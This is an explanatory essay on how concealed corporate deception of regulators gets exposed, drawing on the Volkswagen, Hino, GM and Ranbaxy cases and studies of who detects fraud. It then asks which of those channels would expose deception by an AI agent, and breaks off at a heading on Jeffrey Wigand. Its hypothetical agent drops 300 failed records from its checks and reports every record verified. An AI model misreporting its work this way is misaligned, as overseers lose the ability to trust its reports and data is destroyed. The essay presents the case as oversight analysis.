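# How concealed corporate deception of regulators was exposed, and which of the same channels would exist for an AI agent

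## How firms hide things from regulators, and what it takes to expose them

A regulator is a public body that enforces rules on an industry and can withhold something the industry needs, such as permission to sell a medicine or a car. Firms have often deceived regulators, sometimes for decades. Carmakers have cheated on exhaust tests, and tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking. The deceptions that ended were usually exposed by an employee who reported them, an accident, a lawsuit that forced the firm to hand over documents, a measurement by outside researchers, or a journalist. Each of these is an exposure channel, a route by which hidden conduct becomes known outside the group that hides it.

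The five channels developed around human organisations, where people who hide something have colleagues, keep files and sell products that outsiders can take apart. Companies now also give work to AI systems that act with little supervision and can mislead people too. Whether any of the channels would expose deception by these systems depends on how the channels expose corporate deception, and on how little a regulator normally sees.

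### What a regulator gets to see

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the pollutants in car exhaust, and carmakers need its certificate of conformity to sell a model in the United States. In certification, here and in other industries, a regulator approves a product for sale based on evidence that it meets the standard, and most of that evidence comes from the firm seeking approval.

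*EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), a report by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, describes how the agency certifies vehicle emissions. The carmaker sorts its vehicles into test groups that share an engine and emission-control design. It runs examples through five standard driving cycles on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that stands in for the road, and sends the EPA the results. It must also list every device, including software, that changes the emission controls in response to conditions such as temperature, speed or gear. EPA staff read the application, choose some vehicles to retest at the agency's laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, partly at random and partly on suspicion, and then grant or refuse the certificate.

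The EPA calls this second look confirmatory testing, and it covers 10% to 15% of the vehicles that makers test for certification, according to *Motor Vehicle Emissions and Fuel Economy Compliance (Renewal)*, the agency's justification for the paperwork it asks of the industry. Once the cars are on the road, makers must test some customers' vehicles at around 10,000 and 50,000 miles, and they report those results themselves. Yacobucci (2015), a researcher for the US Congress, wrote in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that the agency itself checks only a few dozen cars in use each year, and that the whole arrangement "largely depends on industry self-reporting".

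Testing a small sample can still catch a firm that makes up its numbers, because a second test gives a different result. The EPA caught Hino Motors this way. Hino is a Toyota subsidiary that builds diesel truck engines and certifies them under a parallel programme. The EPA's *Hino Motors, a Toyota Subsidiary, Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2025) reports that the company's engineers altered test data and in some cases invented results without running any test, and that the agency's confirmatory testing led to the discovery. The discovery took a long time, since the false applications Hino admitted ran from 2010 to 2019, and a panel it commissioned traced falsified data back to at least 2003, according to Claims Journal's *Toyota's Hino Motors Pleads Guilty to US Emissions Fraud, Fined $1.6B* (2025).

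Testing more units does not expose a product that meets the standard whenever the official test is running. The main EPA emissions cycle lasts 1,874 seconds, and the regulations publish how fast the car must go throughout, so a manufacturer can write software that recognises the cycle. A part or program that weakens the emission controls in normal driving, while the vehicle still passes the official test, is legally called a defeat device. If the EPA had retested every car that Volkswagen submitted, every car would have passed again.

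The EPA gave the inspector general three reasons for having missed that case until 2015. Diesel cars were too small a share of the market to merit special oversight, the firm had not disclosed the software, and the agency relied completely on its standard test cycles when it checked carmakers' results. Outside experts added that nobody had seen a clear red flag, and that everyone had assumed penalties and reputational damage would be enough of a deterrent. The programme was suited to catching carmakers' mistakes, but it could do little about a carmaker that planned its deception around the test. More government testing does not solve this by itself. Yacobucci pointed out that the European system, which relies more on government tests before sale, had missed the same software.

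After 2015 the EPA added special testing, which uses cycles that makers cannot know in advance and portable instruments that measure exhaust on the road, and it soon found defeat devices at other manufacturers. These tests need staff, but the inspector general found that the programme's staff numbers had stayed flat since 2012 while applications and cars on the road increased. In December 2025, WEMU's *AFGE union workers at Ann Arbor's EPA lab face continuing challenges* (2025) reported a union's account that departures had reduced what the Ann Arbor laboratory can do.

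### Deception, rule-breaking and honest error

A car with an illegal defeat device does not prove that anyone lied. According to a footnote in the 2018 audit, the EPA's position is that such devices can also come from poor design decisions or from engineers who did not fully understand how the engine and its emission controls interact. The product is illegal even if the error was honest.

Breaking a rule is also different from deceiving the body that enforces it. A carmaker that reports, as the rules require, that its vehicles fail a standard at 50,000 miles has broken a rule but has not deceived the regulator. Deception requires knowingly making a false statement or concealing something. *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, the general American statute on lying to the federal government, makes it a crime to falsify or conceal a material fact "knowingly and willfully", with up to five years in prison in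 ordinary cases. Prosecutors treat the two wrongs as distinct. When the Justice Department (2025) charged Hino with a single conspiracy, it listed defrauding the EPA and violating the Clean Air Act as separate aims.

In the General Motors ignition switch case, the concealment charge covers only part of the time that the company knew of problems with the switch. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and could disable the front airbags. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*, engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the switch moved too easily. In 2004 and 2005, after reports of stalling, the company considered a fix, decided that the problem was not a safety issue, and assured the public that it was not. The charge begins in the spring of 2012,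 when GM staff investigating crashes connected the switch to airbags that had not deployed.

From then on the company was breaking a rule, since carmakers must report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, within five business days. GM took about 20 months. It also deceived the regulator, according to the charges filed by the Justice Department (2015). GM staff gave presentations to the agency in October 2012 and November 2013 that left the misleading impression that the company dealt promptly with known defects, including airbag failures. The 2005 assurance was wrong and may have been reckless, but the concealment that prosecutors could charge depended on what people inside the company knew by 2012.

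### Four stages of exposure

Anyone outside the firm starts without that knowledge, and exposure usually has to build it up in four stages.

Exposure tends to begin with an anomaly, an observation that does not fit what the firm has told the regulator and that no one can yet explain. Anomalies take fairly little effort to record and are easy to overlook. In Colorado, remote-sensing instruments that read the exhaust of passing cars recorded odd Volkswagen readings before the study that first alerted the EPA. Analysts found these readings when they later went back over the data. The EPA used such data only occasionally, and the readings had led to nothing.

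Next, somebody has to offer a rival explanation that survives the firm's denials. Many cases fail at this stage, because the firm knows its product best and nearly always has an innocent explanation. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and said that a voluntary recall would solve it. GM's position in 2005 was harder to attack, because the company admitted the fault and disputed only its importance. It was public knowledge by then that the cars could stall, but GM did not correct that claim until 2014. Disproving an innocent explanation usually takes a test for which the two explanations predict different results. If a fault causes high emissions readings, for example, repairing it should bring them down.

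Proving intent requires evidence that the firm knew the truth and hid it, not just evidence that something is wrong. This evidence has to come from inside the firm, through documents, testimony or a confession, because testing the product cannot supply it.

The last stage is an official finding, in which a regulator, prosecutor or court with power over the firm establishes what happened. A regulator can sometimes make a finding without proof of intent. For example, widespread failures in customers' cars can lead to a recall whether or not anybody lied. The recall may be enough to stop the harm, but any deception is then recorded as a defect.

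The order can vary, and an employee with the right memo may provide proof of intent before anyone outside has noticed an anomaly. One person rarely supplies everything. In Hino's case, the EPA's laboratory found that something was wrong, a panel appointed by the company worked out how far back the falsification went, and prosecutors secured the admission of guilt. Statistics on who uncovers corporate fraud count only the person or body whose action first leads to its exposure, so a channel that rarely comes first may still be the one that proves intent.

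### Four needs of any channel

Whichever stage a channel serves, it works only if some person or body has access to the facts, has a motive to speak, is independent of the deceiver, and can reach someone with power who listens.

The vehicle programme has an example of each need going unmet. The EPA's laboratory could measure exhaust but lacked access to the software, and depended on the maker to tell it about that. Hino's engineers had full access, having altered the data themselves, but no evident reason to speak. Carmakers that test their customers' cars have access and a legal duty to report, but they are checking their own work, and Volkswagen's results from those tests raised no alarm. The Colorado data came from a source with no stake in the matter, but nobody with power was paying attention to it.

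Prosecutors seem to have had much the same list in mind when they settled with General Motors in 2015. The agreement required the company to accept an outside monitor for three years, who could read its records and interview any employee. The monitor could not be anyone who had ever worked for GM or opposed it in a legal proceeding. Employees got an anonymous telephone line for reports and a promise that nobody would suffer for using it. The prosecutors received written reports at least every four months.

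The arrangement had gaps. GM paid the monitor and could nominate candidates. Attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep communications with its lawyer confidential, still covered some of the files. The monitor could examine the company's procedures but had no authority to judge whether particular decisions about defects were correct. Even a channel that the government deliberately designs, backed by a criminal charge against the firm, meets the four needs only in part.

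### When the deceiver is an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools and acting on other computer systems. Its developer is the company that trains and runs the underlying model. Suppose a firm has an agent move 40,000 customer records to a new database overnight and check each one. The check fails on 300 records. The agent removes them from the checklist and writes in its morning summary that it moved and verified every record. The staff read the summary and delete the old database.

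The distinctions from the corporate cases carry over quite well. If the checking program had a bug and the agent passed on its output faithfully, the summary was an honest error. If the agent skipped the check against instructions and reported skipping it, it broke a rule but deceived nobody. In the story as told, the transcript (the stored record of what the agent was told, wrote and did) shows that the agent received the 300 failures and then wrote the opposite. An agent deceives, in the sense that matters here, when it has the correct information but leads people to believe something false, and the false belief serves what it is pursuing. For practical purposes, it is enough that the falsehood is not accidental, whether or not a machine can intend anything. It is not accidental if, for instance, it appears when the truth would count as failure but not otherwise.

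The staff in the example were in roughly the same position as the EPA is with a carmaker. They had a report from the party whose work they were judging, and they could have sampled the database themselves but did not.

When a developer deceives a regulator about its AI, that is ordinary corporate deception, even if it involves leaving out of a safety filing the tests that its model failed. Employees know about it and a court can demand their e-mails, so the existing channels for exposing corporate deception don't need to change. This case is easy to confuse with one in which an AI agent itself deceives the regulator.

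In the other case, the agent itself deceives its developer, the evaluators who test it or the people who use it. The developer is then among the deceived, so its engineers, who would be the obvious witnesses if their employer were lying, may know no more than the public does. But the developer holds the transcripts and can read them without a court order. It also has its own reasons to want the truth, at least as long as the truth would not prevent a product launch. This is the case considered here, and the corporate record is an uncertain guide to it.

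An AI agent's deception can also lead to concealment by the company that developed it. If the developer learns that its agent has been deceiving people and doesn't tell a regulator it is required to inform, the developer is itself concealing the deception, and when its staff found out matters as much as it did at General Motors.

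## Who detects corporate fraud first, and how much is never detected

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, *Journal of Finance*, 2010) counted first detectors, those whose action first led to a fraud's exposure, in a large set of American cases. The same economists later estimated how much fraud is never detected.

Both studies are about companies that misled investors, which is not the same as misleading a regulator. The two overlap because a company that breaks some other law and keeps quiet about it often misleads its shareholders too. This happened in 35% of the cases. For example, when the Justice Department indicted the auction house Sotheby's for price fixing, shareholders sued because the company had not told them that its revenue depended on the arrangement.

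### From 2,171 lawsuits to 216 cases

The economists started from securities class actions, in which shareholders sue together because they believe a company misled them. American law firms file these suits almost automatically when a share price drops, so a serious fraud that comes to light will probably lead to one. But many of the suits have no merit.

A Stanford University database listed 2,171 suits from 1996 to 2004. The economists kept the 501 suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, which are rich enough to attract lawyers. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits about misconduct by someone other than the company, such as an investment bank's handling of a share offering, and suits that settled for less than $3 million. Earlier research had suggested that settlements below about $3 million are mostly payments to end weak cases. Of the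 remaining 230 suits, they removed 14 because the company could not have known the bad news when it made its optimistic statements, which left a final sample of 216.

None of these suits reached a verdict. Insurance for directors and officers does not pay out if a court finds them guilty of securities fraud, so companies settle, almost always without admitting wrongdoing. The economists acknowledge that they cannot tell fraud from gross negligence, or even from mistakes. The sample therefore consists of alleged frauds, and the suits rarely prove intent.

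To find out who first detected each alleged fraud, the economists read about 800 news articles per case, from three months before it began until the settlement. A law student and at least one of the economists coded each case separately. A year later the economists coded all the cases again without looking at their earlier answers. They also sent colleagues a 70-page file of the evidence and asked for corrections.

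The economists wanted to know who set each scandal off, and this was often not the person the press credited. Newspapers called Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, the whistleblower at the energy company, which collapsed in 2001 after its accounting fraud came out. The economists instead credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*.

To check the dates on which they thought each fraud had surfaced, they looked at share prices around those dates and found an average fall of 20% over two days. This is good evidence that the dates were right, but it can't confirm who supplied the information.

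Short sellers are investors who profit when a share price falls, so they have a reason to spread bad news about a company but none to reveal themselves as its source. The economists therefore reassigned first detection to a short seller in cases where bets against the company had risen far above their level of the previous year. This raised the number of short-seller cases from 5 to 22, so 17 of the 22 rest on a trading pattern and not on evidence that a short seller disclosed anything.

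### Who came first

In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own management or board revealed the problem, mostly after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The percentages below are shares of the other 152 cases, with employees who went around their management classed as an external channel.

| First detector | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share when weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
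| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Dyck and colleagues circulated an earlier version in 2007 with somewhat different shares: 19% for employees, 16% for industry regulators and 14% for the media.

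No single type of detector comes first in most cases. Auditors, who check company accounts, and the SEC, which regulates American securities markets, are the two bodies with an explicit duty to look for this kind of fraud, and together they came first in about 17% of cases. Regulators of particular industries, such as the agencies for medicines or aviation, were first twice as often as the SEC. They already collect a lot of information for other purposes, and it sometimes reveals a financial fraud.

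The table only partly matches the five exposure channels. It has no row for accidents because it records who acted, not what prompted them, so a fraud exposed by accident would be credited to whoever followed it up. The media row includes academic publications. Lawyers came first in only five cases, although the economists point out that private lawsuits can still punish fraud and make other people's claims more credible.

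The last column weights each case by the settlements and fines that followed. The economists capped the largest sums because Enron ($7.4 billion) and the services company Cendant ($9.7 billion) would otherwise have dominated the results. Weighting changes little except for the media, whose share rises from 13% to 24%. Journalists gain more from a story about a huge fraud at a famous company. The economists conclude that the press can't be expected to monitor smaller companies or more technical violations, and much deception of regulators is technical.

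### Access, reward and retaliation

Employees are most often the first to detect corporate fraud. Dyck and colleagues argue that few frauds, if any, can go ahead without several employees knowing. In their statistical model, a potential detector with inside information was 15 percentage points more likely to be the one who exposed a fraud. This advantage disappeared when they weighted cases by size, perhaps because outsiders are more willing to investigate large frauds.

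Financial rewards also seem to matter. In healthcare, employees were first in 41% of cases, against 14% in all other industries. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so employees there can often bring a qui tam suit, a lawsuit on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. Regulated industries in general showed no such effect, and differences in the number of management layers did not explain it. The prospect of a reward did not seem to attract more baseless claims, since 13 of 30 healthcare suits (43%) failed the screening for merit, compared with 272 of 471 (58%) elsewhere.

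The healthcare figure is based on 7 cases out of 17, so if the economists had coded two of those 7 differently, it would have been 29%. The difference from other industries is still large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Employees who exposed fraud often suffered for it. In 10 of the 27 employee cases that the economists examined in detail, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. In 82% of the cases with a named whistleblower, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. Not all of these were reprisals in the ordinary sense. Those counted include a vice president of the hospital company HealthSouth whom a court sentenced to 27 months, and a newly appointed chief executive who forced his company to disclose its problems and then resigned. But the figure also leaves out everyone who said nothing because they expected to suffer. The economists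 point out that people who came forward had presumably judged the consequences bearable, so their experience understates what the average employee would face.

Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with around 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out some other way. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed in response to Enron and similar scandals, took the choice of auditor away from managers and gave it to independent directors. Auditors were the first to expose 6% of the external cases among frauds that ended before the act, and 24% among those that ended afterwards. The employee share fell from 18% to 13%, even though the act gave whistleblowers new protection. Many rules changed at once, so these shifts can't be attributed to any one of them, and the later group has only 38 cases. But the shifts do suggest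 that the shares in the table depend on the law at the time, and that people with access to evidence of fraud and a duty to report it can fail to do so until their incentives change.

### Fraud against the employer

Tips play a much larger role in a different set of statistics. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects cases from its members. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, which was internal audit according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Employee tips therefore uncovered about 24% of all the frauds.

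Most of these frauds have little in common with Volkswagen's. Occupational fraud means misusing an employer's resources through one's job for personal gain. Theft or misuse of the employer's assets occurred in 90% of the cases, and falsified company accounts in only 6%. The median loss was $104,000, compared with median settlements and fines of $34 million in the class-action study. Members chose which cases to submit, and ACFE acknowledges that the cases do not represent all occupational fraud.

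The larger difference is who receives the tip. An employer whose bookkeeper is stealing is the victim and wants to know, but an employee who discovers that the company is deceiving a regulator may have nobody to tell inside the company except the people responsible. The 43% therefore can't be used to estimate how often tips end that kind of deception. It is more relevant to an AI agent that deceives its developer, since the developer is then in the employer's position. But the figure depends on colleagues, customers and suppliers who noticed and reported something, and an AI agent may not have any.

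### Estimating the fraud that nobody finds

The detection likelihood is the share of all frauds committed that are ever caught. It can't come from counting, because nobody can count the frauds that stayed hidden. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Dyck et al. inferred it, starting from a basic rule of probability:

Pr(F) = Pr(F, caught) / Pr(caught | F)

Pr(F) is the probability that a company is committing fraud. Pr(F, caught) is the probability that it is committing fraud and gets caught, which researchers can estimate from known cases. Pr(caught | F), the detection likelihood, is the probability that a company committing fraud gets caught. If 3 companies in 100 are committing fraud and get caught, and the detection likelihood is one half, then 6 in 100 are committing fraud.

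The collapse of Arthur Andersen made it possible to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen, one of the five largest American auditing firms, audited Enron. It fell apart after the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, and its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the books they took over. Journalists and short sellers were also looking for similar fraud at these companies. Andersen's former clients therefore came under much closer scrutiny than other companies, for a reason unrelated to their own conduct.

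The economists counted frauds that had begun before 30 November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. These frauds were already under way, so the prospect of extra scrutiny could not have deterred companies from starting them.

Estimating the detection likelihood from this comparison requires assuming that Andersen's clients had been committing fraud as often as other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud among them. If both assumptions hold, the rate found among former Andersen clients is the true rate of fraud, and the lower rate found elsewhere reflects only the fraud that normally gets caught. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives the detection likelihood.

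Accounting restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, show how this works. The economists left out corrections of clerical errors. Their sample had 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, with 168 restatements in total and a detection likelihood of 0.337. Those published figures imply about 51 restatements among the former Andersen clients and 117 among the others:

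- Former Andersen clients: 51 / 353 = 14.4%
- Other companies: 117 / 2,404 = 4.9%
- Detection likelihood: 4.9 / 14.4 = 0.34

If the other companies had the same underlying rate of 14.4%, about 347 of them had something to correct. Only 117 made corrections, which would leave about 230 cases hidden.

The economists repeated the calculation with three other measures. Their estimates of the share of fraud detected were 0.29 using frauds that auditors detected, 0.47 using securities class actions and 0.52 using SEC enforcement cases. Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It combines the restatements with the auditor-detected frauds, because new auditors are well placed to find accounting problems but not offenses such as price fixing. This estimate implies that total fraud is about three times detected fraud, with an interval from 2.2 to 4.1 times.

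In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that was later caught. Dividing that by 0.332, the estimated share of frauds that are caught, gives 10.2% as the share of large companies committing securities fraud, whether or not it was caught. Among 1,000 large companies, about 102 would be committing securities fraud in a given year. About 34 of them would eventually be exposed and 68 would not.

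### How far to trust the estimate

Andersen's reputation after Enron casts doubt on the assumption that its clients were no worse than other companies, so the economists tested it in two ways. In 1998–2000, Andersen's clients were not significantly worse than other companies on any of eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting. The economists also repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. The ratio between the two groups was close to 1 for SEC enforcement cases (0.98) and restatements (1.12), as expected if the groups were alike. It was 0.63 for class actions, which fits the assumption less well, but with only 53 cases the difference from 1 was not statistically significant.

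The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud is certainly too strong. The paper cites an estimate that a quarter of Andersen's clients changed auditing firms but kept the same partner, who had moved with them. Any fraud that went undetected makes the Andersen rate too low and the estimated likelihood of detection too high, so the economists call 0.33 an upper bound.

The economists do not discuss a possible bias in the other direction. Nervous new auditors may have insisted on correcting borderline entries that few people would call misconduct, which would make normal detection look worse than it is. This matters because restatements make up 168 of the 189 events behind the best estimate. Dividing by the detection likelihood implies that 41% of large companies misreport their accounts in an average year, but the economists are cautious about restatements and decline to conclude that 41%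 misreport severely.

The 10% figure also relies on applying a detection likelihood measured on accounting problems to class actions, many of which concern other kinds of fraud. With the class actions' own ratio of 0.47, the result would be 7.2%. The economists prefer the higher number because heavier scrutiny by auditors would not have exposed those other frauds. That seems reasonable, but the choice accounts for a good part of the 10% estimate.

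Most of the other studies they cite give higher estimates. A survey of 169 chief financial officers suggested that 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance, and a model based on accounting ratios gave the same figure. Another model estimated that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts, with a detection likelihood of only 0.06. These figures depend heavily on how serious the conduct must be to count. Among smaller companies, the detection likelihood for class actions was 0.29, probably because lawyers have less reason to sue a company that can't pay much.

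### Learning only from exposed cases

The table of first detectors has no such correction. It leaves out frauds that were never caught and those that a company's own board stopped before anyone outside heard of them. The 17% share for employees therefore means that an employee was the first to detect about one in six of the frauds that came out through an external channel, not one in six of all frauds.

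Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of how many frauds employees expose. Employees were the first to expose 26 of the 216 cases, or 12%. If only a third of frauds ever surface, employees are the first to expose about 4% of all frauds, even though several employees probably know about nearly every one. The studies define fraud differently, so the 4% is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it suggests that employees who know about a fraud usually stay silent.

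The split between employees and the media is uncertain too. Dyck and colleagues credited the media only when a story attributed its information to nobody else, named or unnamed, so a reporter who protected an insider by not mentioning a source at all would count as the first detector. They concede that this makes employees look less important than they are. In the 112 cases where they were most confident about the first detector, employees were first in 19% and the media in 12%, so the error may be modest.

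These data include cheating a regulator only if it also cost shareholders money, and the sample excludes foreign companies such as Volkswagen and Hino. Hidden frauds may also differ in kind from exposed ones. A defeat device, for example, is designed to pass the test that would otherwise reveal it, and exposed frauds will include few of the deceptions that were best at this.

For AI agents, a developer could make an estimate like the Andersen one without waiting for a scandal. It could pick transcripts at random, have reviewers examine them much more thoroughly than usual, and compare the rate of deception they find with the rate its routine checks find in the rest. Because the selection is random, the chosen transcripts would not be systematically worse than the others, and an agent could not adapt to a review it did not expect. The developer would still have to assume that thorough review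 finds everything. If an agent's false statements got past the careful reviewers as well as the routine checks, the two rates would be close, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it was catching nearly all the deception.

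## Employees who report, and who could report an AI agent

Employees who know about a corporate fraud usually stay silent. To end a deception, an insider has to find out about it, gather evidence that an outsider can check, choose someone to tell, and convince that person. People drop out at each step. Dinesh Thakur, a manager at the Indian drugmaker Ranbaxy, completed every step, and it still took almost eight years for the company to plead guilty.

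### What Thakur found at Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy made generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of brand-name medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a generic based largely on the maker's own data, including bioequivalence tests, which check that the copy reaches the bloodstream as the original does. Eban (2013), in *Dirty medicine*, reconstructed the case from more than 1,000 confidential company documents, from FDA and court records, and from interviews with employees and regulators.

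On 18 August 2004 Thakur's boss, the head of research Rajinder Kumar, showed him a letter from the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO inspectors had found identical results for different patients at Vimta, a contractor that ran clinical tests of Ranbaxy's AIDS medicines. Vimta says it carried out the studies as required. Another executive had told Kumar that the problem went well beyond Vimta, so Kumar asked Thakur to check every drug in every market, which is how Thakur learned the rest.

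Thakur gave each of his project managers a region and asked them to compare the company's manufacturing data with what it had told regulators there. After ten days they had enough for a four-page report to the chief executive, Brian Tempest. The comparison showed that the filings were false. Of 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000, Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested eight. Company scientists said that managers had told them to use brand-name drugs in place of Ranbaxy's own in bioequivalence tests. Thakur's staff also heard that officials had once forged and backdated a procedure, then left the paper overnight in a steam room to make it look old. These accounts suggested that people at the company knew the filings were false.

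In late 2004 Kumar presented 24 slides to five members of the board's scientific committee, describing fabricated data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. He proposed withdrawing every compromised drug, repeating the suspect tests and telling regulators. The directors were mostly silent, and he resigned within two days. Ranbaxy withdrew the seven AIDS drugs that Vimta had tested from the WHO's approved list and received some praise for it, but its executives decided to disclose nothing else.

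Thakur no longer had anyone at the company to protect him. Three months after the presentation, internal auditors arrived in his department and stayed for ten weeks. In April 2005 the company accused him of looking at pornography at work. He says the IT department had planted his computer's address on the searches. He gave the company his evidence of tampering and resigned on 24 April.

### Getting the FDA to act

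On 15 August 2005, Thakur wrote to regulators in the United States, Britain and Brazil and to the WHO. Using a pseudonym and broken English, he posed as a scientist whom Ranbaxy was forcing to falsify data. Nobody replied. He had hidden his identity to protect himself, but this also hid the position and access to the files that made him credible.

He then wrote to the FDA's commissioner, and an official asked for a conference call. Thakur had hoped to alert regulators without getting further involved, but he agreed. Ten days after the call, the FDA announced its approval of a Ranbaxy AIDS drug for children. When Thakur protested, the official answered that the drug had been approved before he first made contact and that only proof of fraud could reverse the approval.

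The FDA had found Thakur credible. In October 2005 it requested urgent inspections and advised inspectors to collect documents on the day they asked for them, because he had said that staff fabricated records overnight. But it also gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice, as it usually did for inspections abroad. In January 2006 Thakur passed on word from former colleagues that senior managers were camped at the plants, producing records that inspectors might want.

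FDA inspectors passed the plant at Paonta Sahib in December 2004. In February 2006 they went back with Thakur's information and found that staff routinely discarded raw data and that test chambers were full of drug samples with no logbooks to identify them. They probably found these problems because they now knew what to look for, though the plant may have changed in the 14 months between visits. Ranbaxy had been warned, yet the inspectors still found the problems, which suggests that an informant is very useful even to a regulator with a legal right to enter.

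The case then took years. Federal agents searched Ranbaxy's New Jersey headquarters on 14 February 2007. In September 2008 the FDA restricted imports of 30 Ranbaxy products, 11 of which it had approved after Thakur first contacted the agency. In February 2009 it required the company to prove that data from Paonta Sahib were genuine before it would approve drugs made there. The FDA maintains that it acted appropriately on the evidence it had at the time.

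On 13 May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including false statements to the FDA, as part of a $500 million settlement. HHS-OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) divides the total into a criminal fine and forfeiture of $150 million and civil payments of $350 million. The federal government received about $231.8 million of the civil money and the states $118.2 million, according to RTTNews. Thakur received about $48.6 million of the federal share, or 21%, as his reward. Prosecutors charged no executive. The allegedly false claims in the civil settlement ran until September 2010, as Business Standard reported, five years after Thakur's first e-mail.

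### How a qui tam suit runs

Thakur received money because he had become a relator, the person who brings a qui tam suit. He says he did not know what a whistleblower was until 2007, when an organisation helped him find a lawyer. The prospect of a reward therefore can't explain why he reported, though it may help explain how he kept going for another six years.

Relators sue under the False Claims Act, which makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money liable for three times the damage plus penalties. Ranbaxy came under it because government health programmes had paid for its drugs. The steps are these:

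1. The relator hires a lawyer, as the law requires, and files a complaint with a federal court. The court keeps it on a secret docket. Only the judge and the Justice Department receive copies, and the company does not learn of it.
2. The relator gives the government a written disclosure of "substantially all material evidence and information" that he or she has, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 932*.
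3. The government must investigate. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days, and prosecutors can ask the court for longer. Thakur filed in 2007, and the court did not unseal his complaint until the plea in 2013.
4. The government either takes over the case or declines it. If it declines, the relator may carry on alone.
5. If the suit recovers money, the relator typically receives between 15% and 30%.

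The secrecy protects the whistleblower when the danger is greatest and lets investigators work before the company can destroy records. It also keeps the public uninformed, and in the Ranbaxy case patients kept taking the drugs.

Insiders also have a reason to file quickly, because once somebody has filed a suit, only the government may bring a related one based on the same facts, according to the statute text on CustomsMobile. An employee who waits may lose the reward to a colleague.

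Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits, which are brought on the government's behalf, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The previous record was 980. Settlements and judgments in qui tam suits, including those filed in earlier years, exceeded $5.3 billion that year. Filings are only allegations, and the rise could reflect more fraud, better-organised law firms or more willingness to report.

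The courts could still strike down the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions. In 2024 a Florida judge held that relators exercise executive power without the appointment the Constitution requires. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). The court reasoned that a relator holds no continuing office, and it sent two other constitutional objections back to the lower court. Three Supreme Court justices have indicated that they would consider the question in a suitable case.

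### A reward from the road safety regulator

A carmaker that deceives a safety regulator and sells to private motorists receives little federal money, so a qui tam suit usually doesn't work against it. Congress partly filled this gap in 2015 by creating a reward for people in the car industry who report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, reported to NHTSA in 2016 that the company was doing too little about a fault in its Theta II engines, which could seize up and catch fire. He relied on an internal report that Hyundai's quality strategy team had sent to management, according to Yang and Shepardson (2021). The document mattered because the central issue was what management knew and when. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2017 and found that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had delayed recalls and given the agency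 inaccurate information. In 2020 their American units agreed to a civil penalty of $210 million.

In November 2021 the agency paid Kim $24.3 million, the maximum award of 30%. Lieff Cabraser's *NHTSA Awards $24.3M to Whistleblower First in History* (2021) explains that the agency calculated this on the $81 million the companies actually paid to the government. This was the first award under the 2015 law, and the agency had still not proposed detailed rules for the programme, so an engineer deciding in 2016 whether to report could not have known what a report would earn.

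The SEC runs the best-known American programme of this kind. It rewards original information about breaches of securities law with 10% to 30% of the money it collects, if sanctions exceed $1 million. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, pays on similar terms. Whether an insider can expect a reward therefore depends on which law the firm broke, and the worst dangers to the public do not always fall under laws with reward programmes.

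### Jeffrey Wigand and the price of talking

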